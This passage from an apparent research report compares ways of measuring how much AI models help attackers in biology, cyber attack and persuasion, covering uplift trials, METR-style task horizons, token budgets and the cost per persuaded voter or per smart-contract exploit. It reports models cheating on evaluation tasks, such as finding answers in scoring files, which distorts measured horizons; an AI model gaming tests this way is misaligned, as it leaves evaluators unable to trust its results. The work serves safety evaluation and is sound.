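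A month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's initial effect remained. This is consistent with the steeper decline that Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found after five to ten months, though they studied different models and participants.

AISI's experiments compare AI persuasion with no persuasion, so they show a larger effect than AI would add to a campaign that already has human volunteers. Other researchers have therefore compared AI with human persuaders. In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (2025), Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues ran an online quiz with 1,242 people, in which a persuader tried to steer each quiz-taker towards a particular answer, sometimes right and sometimes wrong. Quiz-takers chose that answer 67.5% of the time when the persuader was Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 59.9% of the time when it was a human who earned a bonus for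 success.

Salvi and colleagues found more mixed results in *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), in which 900 people took part in short online debates. When GPT-4 was given a few personal details about its opponent, such as age and politics, the odds that the opponent agreed with it more after the debate were 81% higher than with a human debater. Without those details, GPT-4 had no significant advantage. This conflicts with AISI's finding that personal details hardly matter. AISI's experiments deserve more weight because they are much larger and cover far more models, though the debates were also a different task.

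These two comparisons, like the 2026 one in which AI kept a lead even over elite debaters, measure how well AI persuades in place of a human rather than how much it helps a human persuade. To measure that help, researchers would have to give a random half of a group of canvassers an AI that suggests arguments and compare how much each half persuades the people they talk to. The phishing experiment does include a condition in which a human works with the AI, and the human added almost nothing to what the AI achieved alone.

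The participants' roles also differ. They stand in for attackers in the biology trials and for targets in the persuasion experiments. This partly explains the difference in scale, since nine minutes of a target's time costs much less than eight weeks of a novice's. It also means that persuasion experiments come closer to measuring harm, because they record an actual change in the target, while biology trials record progress towards an attack that the participant will never carry out.

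### Side by side

The table gathers the main results. In the persuasion rows, the person helped is whoever would deploy the AI.

| Study | Who was helped | Baseline | Outcome | Effect | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* | Novices | Internet without AI | Completing three core laboratory tasks | 5.2% with AI, 6.6% without | Eight weeks |
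| *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* | Novices | Internet without AI | Completing a laboratory procedure at the first attempt | 3 of 5 with AI, 1 of 5 without | About three days |
| Zhang and colleagues | Novices | Internet without AI | Accuracy on computer-based biology tasks | Just over 17% with AI, about 5% without | Up to 13 hours per task |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.5 | PhD-level experts | Internet without AI | Marks for a written plan | 1.97 times as high | Four days |
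| *Beam Model Technical Report* | Novices | Another AI model | Marks for a written plan | Mean 0.4 with Beam, 6.6 with Kimi K3 | Five hours |
| Wan and colleagues | Novices and security experts | Internet without AI | Progress through a hacking challenge | No significant change | One challenge per condition |
| Heiding and colleagues | Phishing attackers | Generic or expert-written email | Recipients who clicked | AI 54%, generic 12%, expert 54% | One campaign |
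| *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* | A campaign | No persuasion | Agreement, 0 to 100 | Up to 15.9 points | One conversation |
| Schoenegger and colleagues | A campaign | Human persuaders paid for success | Choosing the answer the persuader wanted | 67.5% with AI, 59.9% with humans | One quiz |
| Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues | A campaign | The public or elite debaters | Agreement, 0 to 100 | 8.2 or 4.6 points more than humans | One conversation |

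The ranking of these effects by ratio depends on the baseline chosen. AI phishing comes first when the baseline is a generic email, with 4.5 times the click rate. Zhang and colleagues' novices follow at about 3.5, then Anthropic's experts at 1.97, the quiz persuaders at 1.13 and Active Site's novices at 0.79. Against an expert's email, the phishing ratio is only 1, which moves cyber from first to second from last.

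Ranking by difference is no better, because the units differ. The 42-point gain in phishing means 42 more people in every hundred clicked. A 15.9-point gain in agreement is an average movement along a scale, which could come from a few people changing their minds completely or from many softening slightly. Anthropic's experts almost doubled their marks for written plans with Opus 4.5, but the plans still averaged several mistakes that would each probably have made the plan fail, so the number of workable plans may not have risen.

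The results can't safely be ranked within biology either. Studies by Active Site and by Zhang and colleagues both tested novices against an internet-only baseline, using models from the same companies and the same few months. One found no significant uplift and the other found a very large one. The most obvious difference is that participants in one study had to carry out the work by hand. Chan and colleagues, who reviewed this research in 2026, warn that the estimates they collected come from studies ranging from written tests to laboratory work and "should not be compared directly". They recommend measuring each part of the work separately, from finding information and planning to carrying out the physical work and recovering from failure.

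Even a reliable uplift ratio would not directly measure the increase in danger. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a hypothetical fivefold uplift in a repeat of Active Site's trial with only a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. A fivefold uplift in phishing or persuasion could raise the likelihood of serious harm by much more or much less.

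## Expert working time and the task horizon

To measure expert working time, testers establish how long a set of tasks takes people with the right skills. They can then run each new model on the same tasks and express its ability in human hours. This requires people only once, whereas an uplift trial needs new volunteers for every new model. The best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate. METR introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), using a success rate of 50%.

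### From timed experts to a horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures the length of a task. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who have about five years' experience on average, and asks them to finish each task as quickly as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which limits the influence of one very slow person. If one expert takes two hours and another takes eight, the task counts as four hours long. For some tasks, METR has no reliable timings and uses estimates instead.

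The model then attempts each task six times, using software that lets it run commands and see the results, and reviewers look for runs in which it cheated. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped line that gives the chance of success at each task length:

p(t) = 1 ÷ [1 + (t ÷ T₅₀)^b]

Here t is the time an expert needs, T₅₀ is the 50% horizon, and b controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals T₅₀, the chance of success is 50% for any value of b.

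The 80% horizon comes from the same curve. An 80% chance is odds of 4 to 1, so (t ÷ T₅₀)^b has to equal one quarter, which gives:

T₈₀ = T₅₀ ÷ 4^(1/b)

A model with a 50% horizon of four hours has an 80% horizon of one hour if b is 1. If b is 0.5, the curve is flatter, so the model fails more often on short tasks and its 80% horizon is 15 minutes.

Real models differ in this way. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, an online guide, lists these values from METR's data file as of October 2026, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

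| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes (21–105) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours (3.9–11.6) | 90 minutes (52–159) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | 17.4 hours (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 hours (1.6–6.7) |

Opus 4.6's horizon is almost twice Gemini's at a 50% success rate but shorter at 80%. The intervals overlap, so neither ranking is secure, but the choice of success rate can change the order of two models and could also change the order of two domains.

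The most useful success rate depends on the consequences of failure for the attacker. A criminal who can try the same intrusion on a thousand companies may accept a 5% chance of success. For the model with a four-hour horizon and b equal to 1, a 5% chance corresponds to tasks of 76 hours. A group trying to make a pathogen may get only a few attempts and want a chance nearer 80%, which corresponds to tasks of one hour.

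Retrying a task often helps less than the curve suggests. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose 50% horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An attacker would therefore gain more by trying many targets than by attacking one repeatedly.

A four-hour horizon refers to how long a task takes human experts, not how long the model works on it. Models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The experts start each task without prior context, so METR compares them to new hires or freelance contractors rather than to employees who know the project well.

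### How firm the numbers are

The tests have too few hard tasks to measure the newest models reliably. Only five of METR's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, and METR labels any horizon above 16 hours unreliable. METR had already noted in January 2026 that its enlarged set had relatively few tasks that the latest models could not do. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), a METR staff member, declined to take the 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 literally, partly because the human times for the longest tasks are more often guesses.

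*Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how much such guesses matter. If the human times are all wrong by as much as individual experts differ from one another, the horizons move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting people who tried a task and failed raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. METR reported in March 2026 that fixing one statistical modelling mistake had cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

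Cheating can affect the measured horizon more than any of this. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same set-up. According to R&D World, the 50% horizon was about 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success, and 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400) if it excluded the runs with cheating. METR considered none of the three figures robust.

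How to treat an unintended solution when judging danger depends on what the model did. Breaking into a test machine by a route the designers had not planned is a skill a real attacker could use, but finding the answer in the scoring files is useless outside the test.

Working time is also an uneven measure of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of two to 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. For longer tasks, difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time. An increase from three minutes to 30 therefore added much less difficulty than an increase from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold.

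METR's newest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), adds longer and more open-ended tasks. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the task horizon keeps doubling about every 3.6 months.

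Progress is harder to establish when a computer can't check the answer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, though the best recent models were graded "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

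Figures from everyday work give a similar result. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. That suggests a 50% horizon of a few hours at most, far below a working week. The success rate also varied by type of work, from 79% on checking training runs to about 25% on complex code for running trained models.

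In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) calculated that at 80% success, benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as those OpenAI found in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam estimated the benchmark horizons from a broader index of test scores, so the multiples are rough. But METR has itself found that models do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when graders judge the whole work instead of running automatic checks.

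A task horizon measured on tidy computer tasks probably overstates practical ability more in biology and persuasion than in cyber. A hacker often knows at once whether an attack has worked, which makes cyber work more like a benchmark. Biologists may wait days to learn that an experiment has failed, and campaigners may never learn which of their messages changed a vote.

### Horizons for cyber attack

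Researchers have applied METR's method to cyber attack more than once. In June 2025, Sean Peters (2025) used five existing sets of hacking tasks and found that the best models had a 50% horizon of six minutes, which was doubling about every five months. The models had one attempt at each task. Many of the human times came from the fastest teams in hacking contests, which made the tasks look shorter than they would be for a typical expert.

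That work led to a larger study by Lyptus Research, a nonprofit that Peters helped form. The study covered 291 tasks and involved ten professional security practitioners. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex had 50% horizons of roughly three hours. The horizon had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019, and every 5.7 months since 2024.

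The two studies found similar recent growth rates but different time horizons. At a doubling time of five months, a six-minute horizon in June 2025 would have grown to about 20 minutes by February 2026, when Opus 4.6 came out. Lyptus's figure is about nine times that. Most of the difference must therefore come from the choice of tasks, the human timings and the number of attempts or tokens allowed, rather than from progress in AI.

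AISI prefers the 80% horizon. It estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, with 2.5 million tokens per task, would succeed four times out of five on tasks similar to AISI's that take an expert 16 minutes. AISI timed human experts on over a third of its tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. In November 2025, it estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. Three months later, its estimate was 4.7 months, and this stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out.

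Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, exceeded both trends, and as of May 2026 AISI could not tell whether they marked a new, faster trend. They had also reached the limit of the test, whose longest task takes an expert 12 hours. Six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 completed five of them on every attempt. Neither model failed often enough on long tasks for AISI to tell where its reliability would start to fall.

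### The effect of the token budget

AISI's figures would have been higher without the 2.5 million token cap. A model uses tokens to reason, run commands, read the output and recover from mistakes, so a small token budget can end an attempt that was going well. AISI concludes in its work on testing budgets that testing with too small a budget underestimates a model's true horizon.

The Decoder reports that Lyptus measured a horizon of 3.1 hours with a budget of two million tokens and 10.5 hours with ten million, a 3.4-fold increase. At Lyptus's rate of one doubling every 5.7 months, the same increase would take about ten months of AI progress. A comparison between a biology test with a large token budget and a cyber test with a small one could be wrong by that much because of the budgets alone.

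More tokens keep helping well beyond those amounts. AISI found that going from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance on its cyber ranges by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. An operator needs no special skill to give a model more tokens.

AISI holds the token budget fixed, which makes models from different years comparable but understates what the newest can do. Recent models gain the most from extra tokens, so a fixed budget probably also understates the growth rate. On its original tasks, METR instead gave models enough computing power for their performance to level off. This is closer to what capability means, but it can't work where performance keeps rising. Evaluators could also base the budget on what a real attacker would pay.

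The token budget helps explain why one model can have very different horizons. METR measured a 50% horizon of 12 hours for Opus 4.6 on software tasks. Lyptus's cyber study measured a quarter of that with a budget of two million tokens, but 10.5 hours with a larger budget. The lower figure therefore doesn't show that the model was much worse at hacking than at software.

### Levels and growth rates

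METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* makes the widest comparison of horizons, using published scores from nine benchmarks. METR estimated how long people take on each benchmark's tasks, then fitted the same kind of curve to the models' scores. Where it had only one overall score per model, it had to assume how steeply success fell with task length.

Horizons on science questions, mathematics contests and software tasks ranged from about 50 to more than 200 minutes. They were 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that involve operating a computer through its screen or a web browser. METR expects horizons for all economically valuable work to span several orders of magnitude.

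These gaps are hard to interpret because the longer horizons may reflect better models, slower human experts, or tasks that take people a long time for reasons that don't apply to computers. On one computer-use benchmark, 75% of the failures involved inaccurate mouse clicks, which are weak evidence about a model's ability to plan.

METR also found that the measure does not work in some fields. The length of a video barely predicted whether a model could answer questions about it, and the price of a freelance programming job did not predict whether a model could complete it. METR therefore excludes a benchmark from its main analysis if doubling the task length multiplies the odds of failure by less than 1.28 for more than half the models.

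Growth rates differed less than the horizons did. The horizon doubled every two to six months on most of the intellectual tasks, and computer-use horizons, though much shorter, grew at a similar pace. Self-driving was the exception, with a doubling time of about 20 months. The table compares some of these results with the software and cyber estimates.

| Source | Tasks | Success rate | Period | Doubling time |
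|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, original estimate | Software and research | 50% | From 2019 | 7 months |
| Metavert, from METR's data | Software and research | 50% | After 2023 | 4.2 months |
| METR, across domains | Contest mathematics | 50% | Recent models | About 3 months |
| Peters | Cyber | 50% | To June 2025 | About 5 months |
| The Decoder, on Lyptus | Cyber | 50% | From 2024 | 5.7 months |
| AISI, earlier estimate | Cyber | 50% and 80% | To November 2025 | 8 months |
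| AISI, later estimate | Cyber | 80% | From late 2024 | 4.7 months |

Doubling times are easier to compare than horizons because many errors cancel out. If testers overestimate how long humans take on every task by a factor of two, every horizon is twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time does not change. ErnestScribbler found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, while the horizons changed much more.

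Errors that grow with task length do not cancel out. For instance, if METR happened to recruit stronger experts for its harder tasks, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and horizons would seem to grow more slowly than they do. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data from METR.

Fithian's result also makes it harder to compare growth rates across domains. If models improve steadily, their time horizon will rise quickly from two to 30 minutes, a range in which longer tasks are hardly more difficult, and then rise more slowly. If the same pattern holds elsewhere, a domain in which models can manage only tasks of a few minutes will appear to be advancing faster than one in which they can manage tasks of several hours. Growth rates are most comparable when the horizons are of similar length and the estimates cover the same years and use the same success rate.

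Even a perfectly measured growth rate doesn't show how long the task horizon is now. Suppose horizons double every four months in two domains, but one starts at ten minutes and the other at five hours. The second would reach a 40-hour working week in a year, and the first in about two years and eight months. Policymakers deciding which domain to safeguard first therefore also need to know the current horizons, which are less reliable than the growth rates.

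### Biology

Expert times are fairly easy to get for biology done on a computer. In Zhang and colleagues' novice study, for example, experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question. METR's comparison included GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions that includes biology, but the best models no longer did worse on the longer questions. METR listed ProtocolQA, a test about laboratory procedures, as a possible future experiment.

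Low human scores complicate the calculation. On one benchmark where people succeeded 72% of the time, METR divided the human time by 0.72 to allow for the failures. Experts averaged only 22.1% on the Virology Capabilities Test. If they spent 20 minutes on a question, the same correction would give a task length of about 90 minutes.

This assumes that an expert who fails has the same chance of success on every new attempt. That may be true for someone who clicks the wrong button, but a virologist who doesn't know why a culture died is unlikely to work it out by answering the same question four more times. On questions that most experts get wrong, the percentage of correct answers is more informative than a task horizon.

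For laboratory work, a measure of skill should count only the hours spent working, because waiting needs no expertise. Growing cells might take a skilled person three hours of work spread over two weeks. Including the waiting would raise the total to 336 hours, over 100 times as long. Waiting still matters to an attacker, because a longer project leaves more time for detection and allows fewer attempts.

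A more basic obstacle is that a language model can't complete a physical procedure alone, so it has no horizon for one under METR's definition. Testers could give it a robotic laboratory, but the result would then depend heavily on the robots. They could instead time only the planning and troubleshooting, but that would leave out much of what made the work difficult for Active Site's novices.

Researchers could also measure the horizon of a person working with the model. They would time experts on laboratory tasks of different lengths, then find the length at which half of novices succeed, with and without AI. In Active Site's study, more than half of the novices in both groups completed the cell-culture task, but only about one in 17 completed all three core tasks. If difficulty rises with length, the 50% horizon of both groups would fall roughly between the length of the cell-culture task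 and the length of all three tasks together.

In a laboratory, longer tasks may not be more likely to fail. A few seconds of careless handling can contaminate a culture and ruin weeks of work, and some long procedures are mostly routine. Anyone reporting a horizon for laboratory work should first check that people and models fail more often on longer tasks, as METR does for its benchmarks.

### Persuasion

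Persuasion is the hardest of the three capabilities to measure by expert working time, because it has no clear end point like code passing its tests. Researchers have to choose one, such as a ten-point rise in agreement or a signature on a petition, and the expert time depends on that choice.

The time needed to persuade someone also depends on the listener. An undecided voter might move ten points in five minutes, while a committed opponent might not move after five hours. If some people will never change their minds, the average time across all listeners is infinite. Averaging only the successful attempts, as METR does, would leave out the most stubborn listeners and make the task look short.

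Researchers could try to keep the audience constant by recruiting people with similar starting views. They would then measure how long human canvassers take to persuade, say, half of these people to agree to sign a petition. But the result would apply only to that issue, group and moment. The same message may take longer to work, or stop working, once opponents have answered it.

Even with a perfectly standardised audience, the length of a conversation is almost no guide to the persuader's skill. Participants in AISI's large experiments typically talked with a model for about nine minutes, and a human persuader would also have needed minutes, because the listener has to read and reply. In Hackenburg and colleagues' study, AI outdid elite debaters at the same task. A task horizon could express this only as the extra time the debaters would have needed to match the AI, and they might never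 have matched it.

Preparation for a campaign is easier to time because it consists of jobs a professional can finish, such as researching a target, writing a set of leaflets and planning which voters to contact. The AI in Heiding and colleagues' phishing study did work of this kind. An evaluator could time experts on these jobs and have independent judges decide whether a model's work is as good. However, this would measure the ability to prepare a campaign rather than to change people's minds.

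### Counting hours, workers and years of experience

A horizon describes the longest single job a model can manage, not how much work it can do. METR counts solving a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could divide up the work.

For some threats, the main danger is volume. If a model held a million nine-minute conversations, human canvassers would need 150,000 hours to do the same, which is a year's work for 75 people at 2,000 hours each. The task horizon would still be nine minutes. Mass phishing is also dangerous mainly because of its volume, while designing a new cyber attack or reconstructing a virus depends more on long chains of connected work.

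Expert-hours capture this volume:

net expert-hours replaced = tasks completed × expert time per task − human time spent supervising and checking

Suppose a model attempts 1,000 tasks a week that would each take an expert two hours, and completes half of them. It has done 1,000 hours of expert work, as much as 25 experts do in a 40-hour week. If someone has to spend 30 minutes checking each attempt, the net saving falls to 500 hours, or 12.5 experts. Checking is often quick in cyber, where it is clear whether an attack gained access to the system, but in biology the only reliable check may be to do the experiment.

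Expert-hours can also measure progress on an unfinished task. AISI reports that the best run by any model released up to February 2026 completed 22 of the 32 steps on its corporate network range, which it equates to roughly six of the 14 hours an expert would need. That is 69% of the steps but only about 43% of the expert time, because the remaining steps were longer.

Uplift trials can use hours too. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), researchers had eight hours of working time to make a model-training program run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. A cyber trial could report the time needed to break into a given network, and a persuasion trial could report the canvasser-hours needed to collect a given number of signatures.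 A biology trial would have to account for the many novices who never finish.

Headcount is easier to picture than hours but also easier to misread. Replacing 25 people's routine work is different from adding 25 experts to a team. If an attacker needs someone with a rare skill, no number of beginners can fill that role. Similarly, a model that completes thousands of short tasks may still fail at the one long task the project depends on.

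Experience levels are meant to describe the quality of the work instead. AISI's Frontier AI Trends Report grades cyber tasks from apprentice to expert level, where tasks typically call for ten years' experience. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses a job title, saying that the company's systems have reached the level of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research under human direction, including tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Few human interns could do such tasks at a skilled researcher's pace, so the title is a loose guide to ability.

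Scales like these are ordinal, as are Anthropic's expert ratings, and years of experience add different amounts of ability in each domain. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, AI's lead over elite debaters was only 3.6 points smaller than its lead over the public, which suggests that elite training added about that much persuasiveness. In virology, by contrast, an untrained person could not do most of an expert's work.

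The value of an expert-hour to an attacker depends on how hard it is to get one elsewhere. A criminal group can hire hackers, so a model that replaces 100 hours of hacking mostly saves it money. Few virologists would knowingly help a terrorist group at any price, so a model that supplies 100 hours of virology might let the group start a project it otherwise couldn't.

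## The cost of achieving a given harm

The cost of achieving a given harm is the least an actor can spend and still expect a stated amount of damage, such as $1 million stolen or 10,000 votes changed. This measure is more direct than working hours, which don't show what an attack would cost because not all expertise is for sale. If the cost falls when a new model comes out, the model has made the harm cheaper. Because costs are in dollars in every domain, they look more comparable across domains than they are.

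### Attempts, successes and the rest of the bill

When an actor can repeat an attack, the basic calculation is:

cost per success = cost per attempt ÷ success probability

At $20 per attempt and a 1% chance of success, each success costs $2,000 on average. An attacker who wanted a 90% chance of at least one success would have to budget for about 230 attempts, or $4,600, which is more than double the average. An estimate of what an attacker should "expect" to spend therefore needs to specify whether it means the average cost or the budget for a given chance of success.

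The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of succeeding and that a failure adds no cost beyond that of the attempt. It describes an attacker who tries many targets better than one who keeps trying the same one.

Average and marginal cost also differ. Suppose an attacker spends $50,000 on preparation and then $100 on each success. The first success costs $50,100, the average over 1,000 successes is $150, and the marginal cost of one more is $100. Marginal cost usually rises eventually, because attackers run out of easy targets.

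Many published cost figures include only the fee for running the model. An attacker may also have to pay for staff, equipment, access to the target and a way of turning the result into money. The smaller the fee's share of the total, the less a cheaper model reduces the attacker's costs. Halving the fee cuts the total by 45% if the fee makes up 90% of it, but by only 1% if the fee makes up 2%.

### The price of a persuaded voter

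Persuasion has the most complete cost estimate, because campaigns already pay known prices for voters' attention. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) compared chatbots with campaign advertising in two survey experiments with 10,417 people in total.

In one experiment, people either talked with Claude 3.5 Sonnet or watched a three-minute video of a teacher. Both the chatbot and the teacher argued that illegal immigrants should be eligible for the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents. The researchers surveyed the participants again five weeks later. The other experiment used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and real campaign videos of 30 to 60 seconds, on immigration, transgender rights and the minimum wage. The chatbots and the videos were about equally persuasive, so any difference in cost had to come from factors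 outside the experiments.

The researchers then bought real conversations in three ways. They assumed that one conversation in 20 persuades someone lastingly, roughly the effect that remained after five weeks in the first experiment. The cost per persuaded voter is therefore 20 times the cost per conversation.

| How people were recruited | Cost per conversation | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|
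| Adverts on Meta's platforms | $3.68 | $74 |
| Adverts on Meta's platforms, plus a $1 reward | $2.64 | $53 |
| Prolific, a website for paid survey volunteers | $2.39 | $48 |

The model cost only about five cents per conversation, or $1 of the $74 spent per persuaded voter. Nearly all the rest was spent getting people to talk. The unpaid Meta campaign reached 14,523 accounts but produced only 650 clicks and 55 conversations, counting everyone who typed at least one message. The $1 reward attracted people who were more interested in the money than the discussion, and 59% of them typed nothing. If only conversations with at least two messages from the voter count, the $53 figure rises to about $73.

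Chen and colleagues priced advertising at $50 per thousand views, or five cents a view, a figure campaign professionals gave them for the 2024 election. Participants in the experiments had to watch the video and pay attention, unlike people waiting for a YouTube clip to start. Chen and colleagues therefore asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of the effect would survive in a real YouTube advert. The answers ranged from 1% to 60%, with a median of 14%. The researchers used the lowest answer, 1%, which means that one viewer in 2,000 is persuaded, so persuading one person costs $100.

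This choice determines which method looks cheaper. With the median answer of 14%, an advert costs about $7 per persuaded voter, far less than any of the chatbot campaigns. The researchers made no such deduction for the chatbot. They acknowledge that this could overstate its effect, since people recruited through Prolific engaged with it more willingly than people recruited through Meta. Someone who chooses to have a conversation is probably paying more attention than someone sitting through an advert, so the deduction for the chatbot should be smaller, but not necessarily zero. The study is weak evidence that chatbots were cheaper than advertising in early 2025, though it is decent evidence that they were not vastly cheaper.

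Chen and colleagues also doubted that the chatbot campaigns could grow. Prolific had about 110,000 active users in the United States, and if all of them took part, 5,500 voters would be persuaded. On Meta, 8,253 people saw the advert with the reward, and 73 had a conversation of at least two messages. At that rate, showing it to 130 million American adults would persuade about 57,000. A month of YouTube adverts could reach 42 million people and persuade 21,000 if only 1% of the experimental effect remained, or 294,000 if 14% remained. The Meta total is higher than the lower YouTube estimate, but it requires reaching three times as many people, and adverts from a university may attract more replies than a campaign's would.

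The study has since appeared in the *Journal of Experimental Political Science*. *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) gives the published range as $48 to $75, almost the same as before. The models it tested are now old, but three of the same researchers have tested newer ones. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, chatbots clearly beat campaign adverts. On immigration, they raised support by 20.3 percentage points on average, compared with 13.5 for a video.

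The gap opened because the video did worse than in the earlier study, perhaps because the participants differed. In that study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had also raised support by 20.3 points on the same question, and the video had raised it by 19.1. If the effects fade at the same rate as before, the cost per voter persuaded by chatbot on this issue is unchanged, while the cost per voter persuaded by advertising is higher.

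A cheaper way of reaching voters would reduce the cost of persuasion much more than a better argument would. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* describes a malicious actor who gains control of AI systems that people already consult about politics. This actor would not have to pay for anyone's attention, so on Chen and colleagues' assumptions the running cost could fall towards the $1 in model fees, though gaining control of the systems might be very expensive.

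### A threshold in votes per dollar

In a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, Karnofsky proposed that a model's persuasive ability calls for stronger safeguards once it dramatically increases the effect of professional persuasion per dollar spent. The effect could be the number of people who change their vote or take some other specific action.

To test for this, an evaluator would ask professional persuaders to design the most cost-effective AI campaign they could. The evaluator would randomly assign volunteers to that campaign, a traditional one or neither, and compare the cost per changed vote with published estimates for television adverts and canvassing. Chen and colleagues' study comes close to this, but the researchers designed the chatbot themselves, and professionals competing to lower the cost might have done better. Kalla, one of the study's authors, had commented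 on the persuasion part of Karnofsky's paper.

This kind of threshold doesn't require putting a value on a vote, because both sides of the comparison are in votes per dollar. It also addresses one of Karnofsky's main worries, that AI could make it easier to turn wealth or computing power into political power. If companies ban political persuasion, the advantage goes to whoever will break the rules. He therefore suggests that when a model crosses the threshold, the best response might sometimes be to let everyone use it for persuasion.

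The result depends heavily on the price of the traditional method. Chen and colleagues' chatbots were 1.4 to 2.1 times as cost-effective as adverts at $100 per persuaded voter, but 7 to 10 times less cost-effective than adverts at $7. Evaluators could reduce this problem by running both campaigns in the field at the same time, instead of using expert opinion to adjust the estimate for one of them.

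Karnofsky's biological threshold assumes an attacker with a college education and a moderate amount of time and money, and is met if the model provides a substantial chance of success. The previous threshold instead fixes the outcome and measures the cost of achieving it. To tell whether the two are equally strict, we would need to know how the chance of success rises with spending in each domain.

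### The price of a working exploit

The clearest cost figures in cyber come from smart contracts, which are blockchain programs that hold and move money automatically. A flaw in one can let an attacker take the money directly, so researchers can let a model attack a copy of the blockchain and measure the simulated theft in dollars.

In October 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues ran GPT-5 once on each of 2,849 recently created contracts that had no known flaws. This cost $3,476, or $1.22 per attempt. The model found two exploitable contracts, so each success cost $1,738. The average takings were $1,847, a profit of $109 per success. The cost per success was over 1,400 times the cost per attempt because almost all the money was spent on contracts where the model found nothing.

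The profit also depended on timing and on the choice of contracts. One of the two flaws was worth about $2,500 on the day of the test but could have yielded nearly $19,000 a few months earlier, when more money was in the market for that token. The researchers had selected contracts with at least $1,000 available to trade. An attacker who moved on to contracts with less would probably have lost money, even though the average attack so far had been profitable.

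Other smart-contract results look far more alarming because they leave out the cost of finding vulnerable contracts. *CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gave models 200 contracts that real attackers had already exploited, and told them which function was flawed and what type of flaw it had. GPT-5.5 took $57.4 million in simulation at an average fee of $2.39 per contract. No real attacker should expect that return of about $120,000 for every dollar spent.

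Claude Opus 4.7 took $45.5 million at a cost of $4.45 per contract, while DeepSeek V4 Pro took $44.7 million at 37 cents per contract. Because the metric is the least an actor can spend to achieve a given harm, evaluators have to test cheap models as well as the most capable ones.

The total amount stolen is also a poor measure of how fast attacks are getting cheaper. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, May 2026) reported that Claude Mythos Preview took $35 million in simulation from 12 recently exploited contracts. It estimated that the takings of Anthropic's models since Opus 4.5 had doubled every 0.7 months. But Xiao and colleagues had found that takings depend mainly on how much money a contract holds, not on how complex the attack is. In their set of recent exploits, two flaws accounted for 92% of the value, so a model can multiply its total by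 exploiting one additional lucrative flaw.

Conventional software is harder to price, because a flaw has no fixed cash value. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model found a 27-year-old flaw that would let an attacker crash computers running the operating system OpenBSD. The successful run cost under $50, but it was one of a thousand runs that cost just under $20,000 in total, and nobody could have known in advance which would succeed. For someone who wanted only that flaw, the cost is therefore closer to $20,000. The runs also produced several dozen other findings, so someone who could use them all would have paid a few hundred dollars for each.

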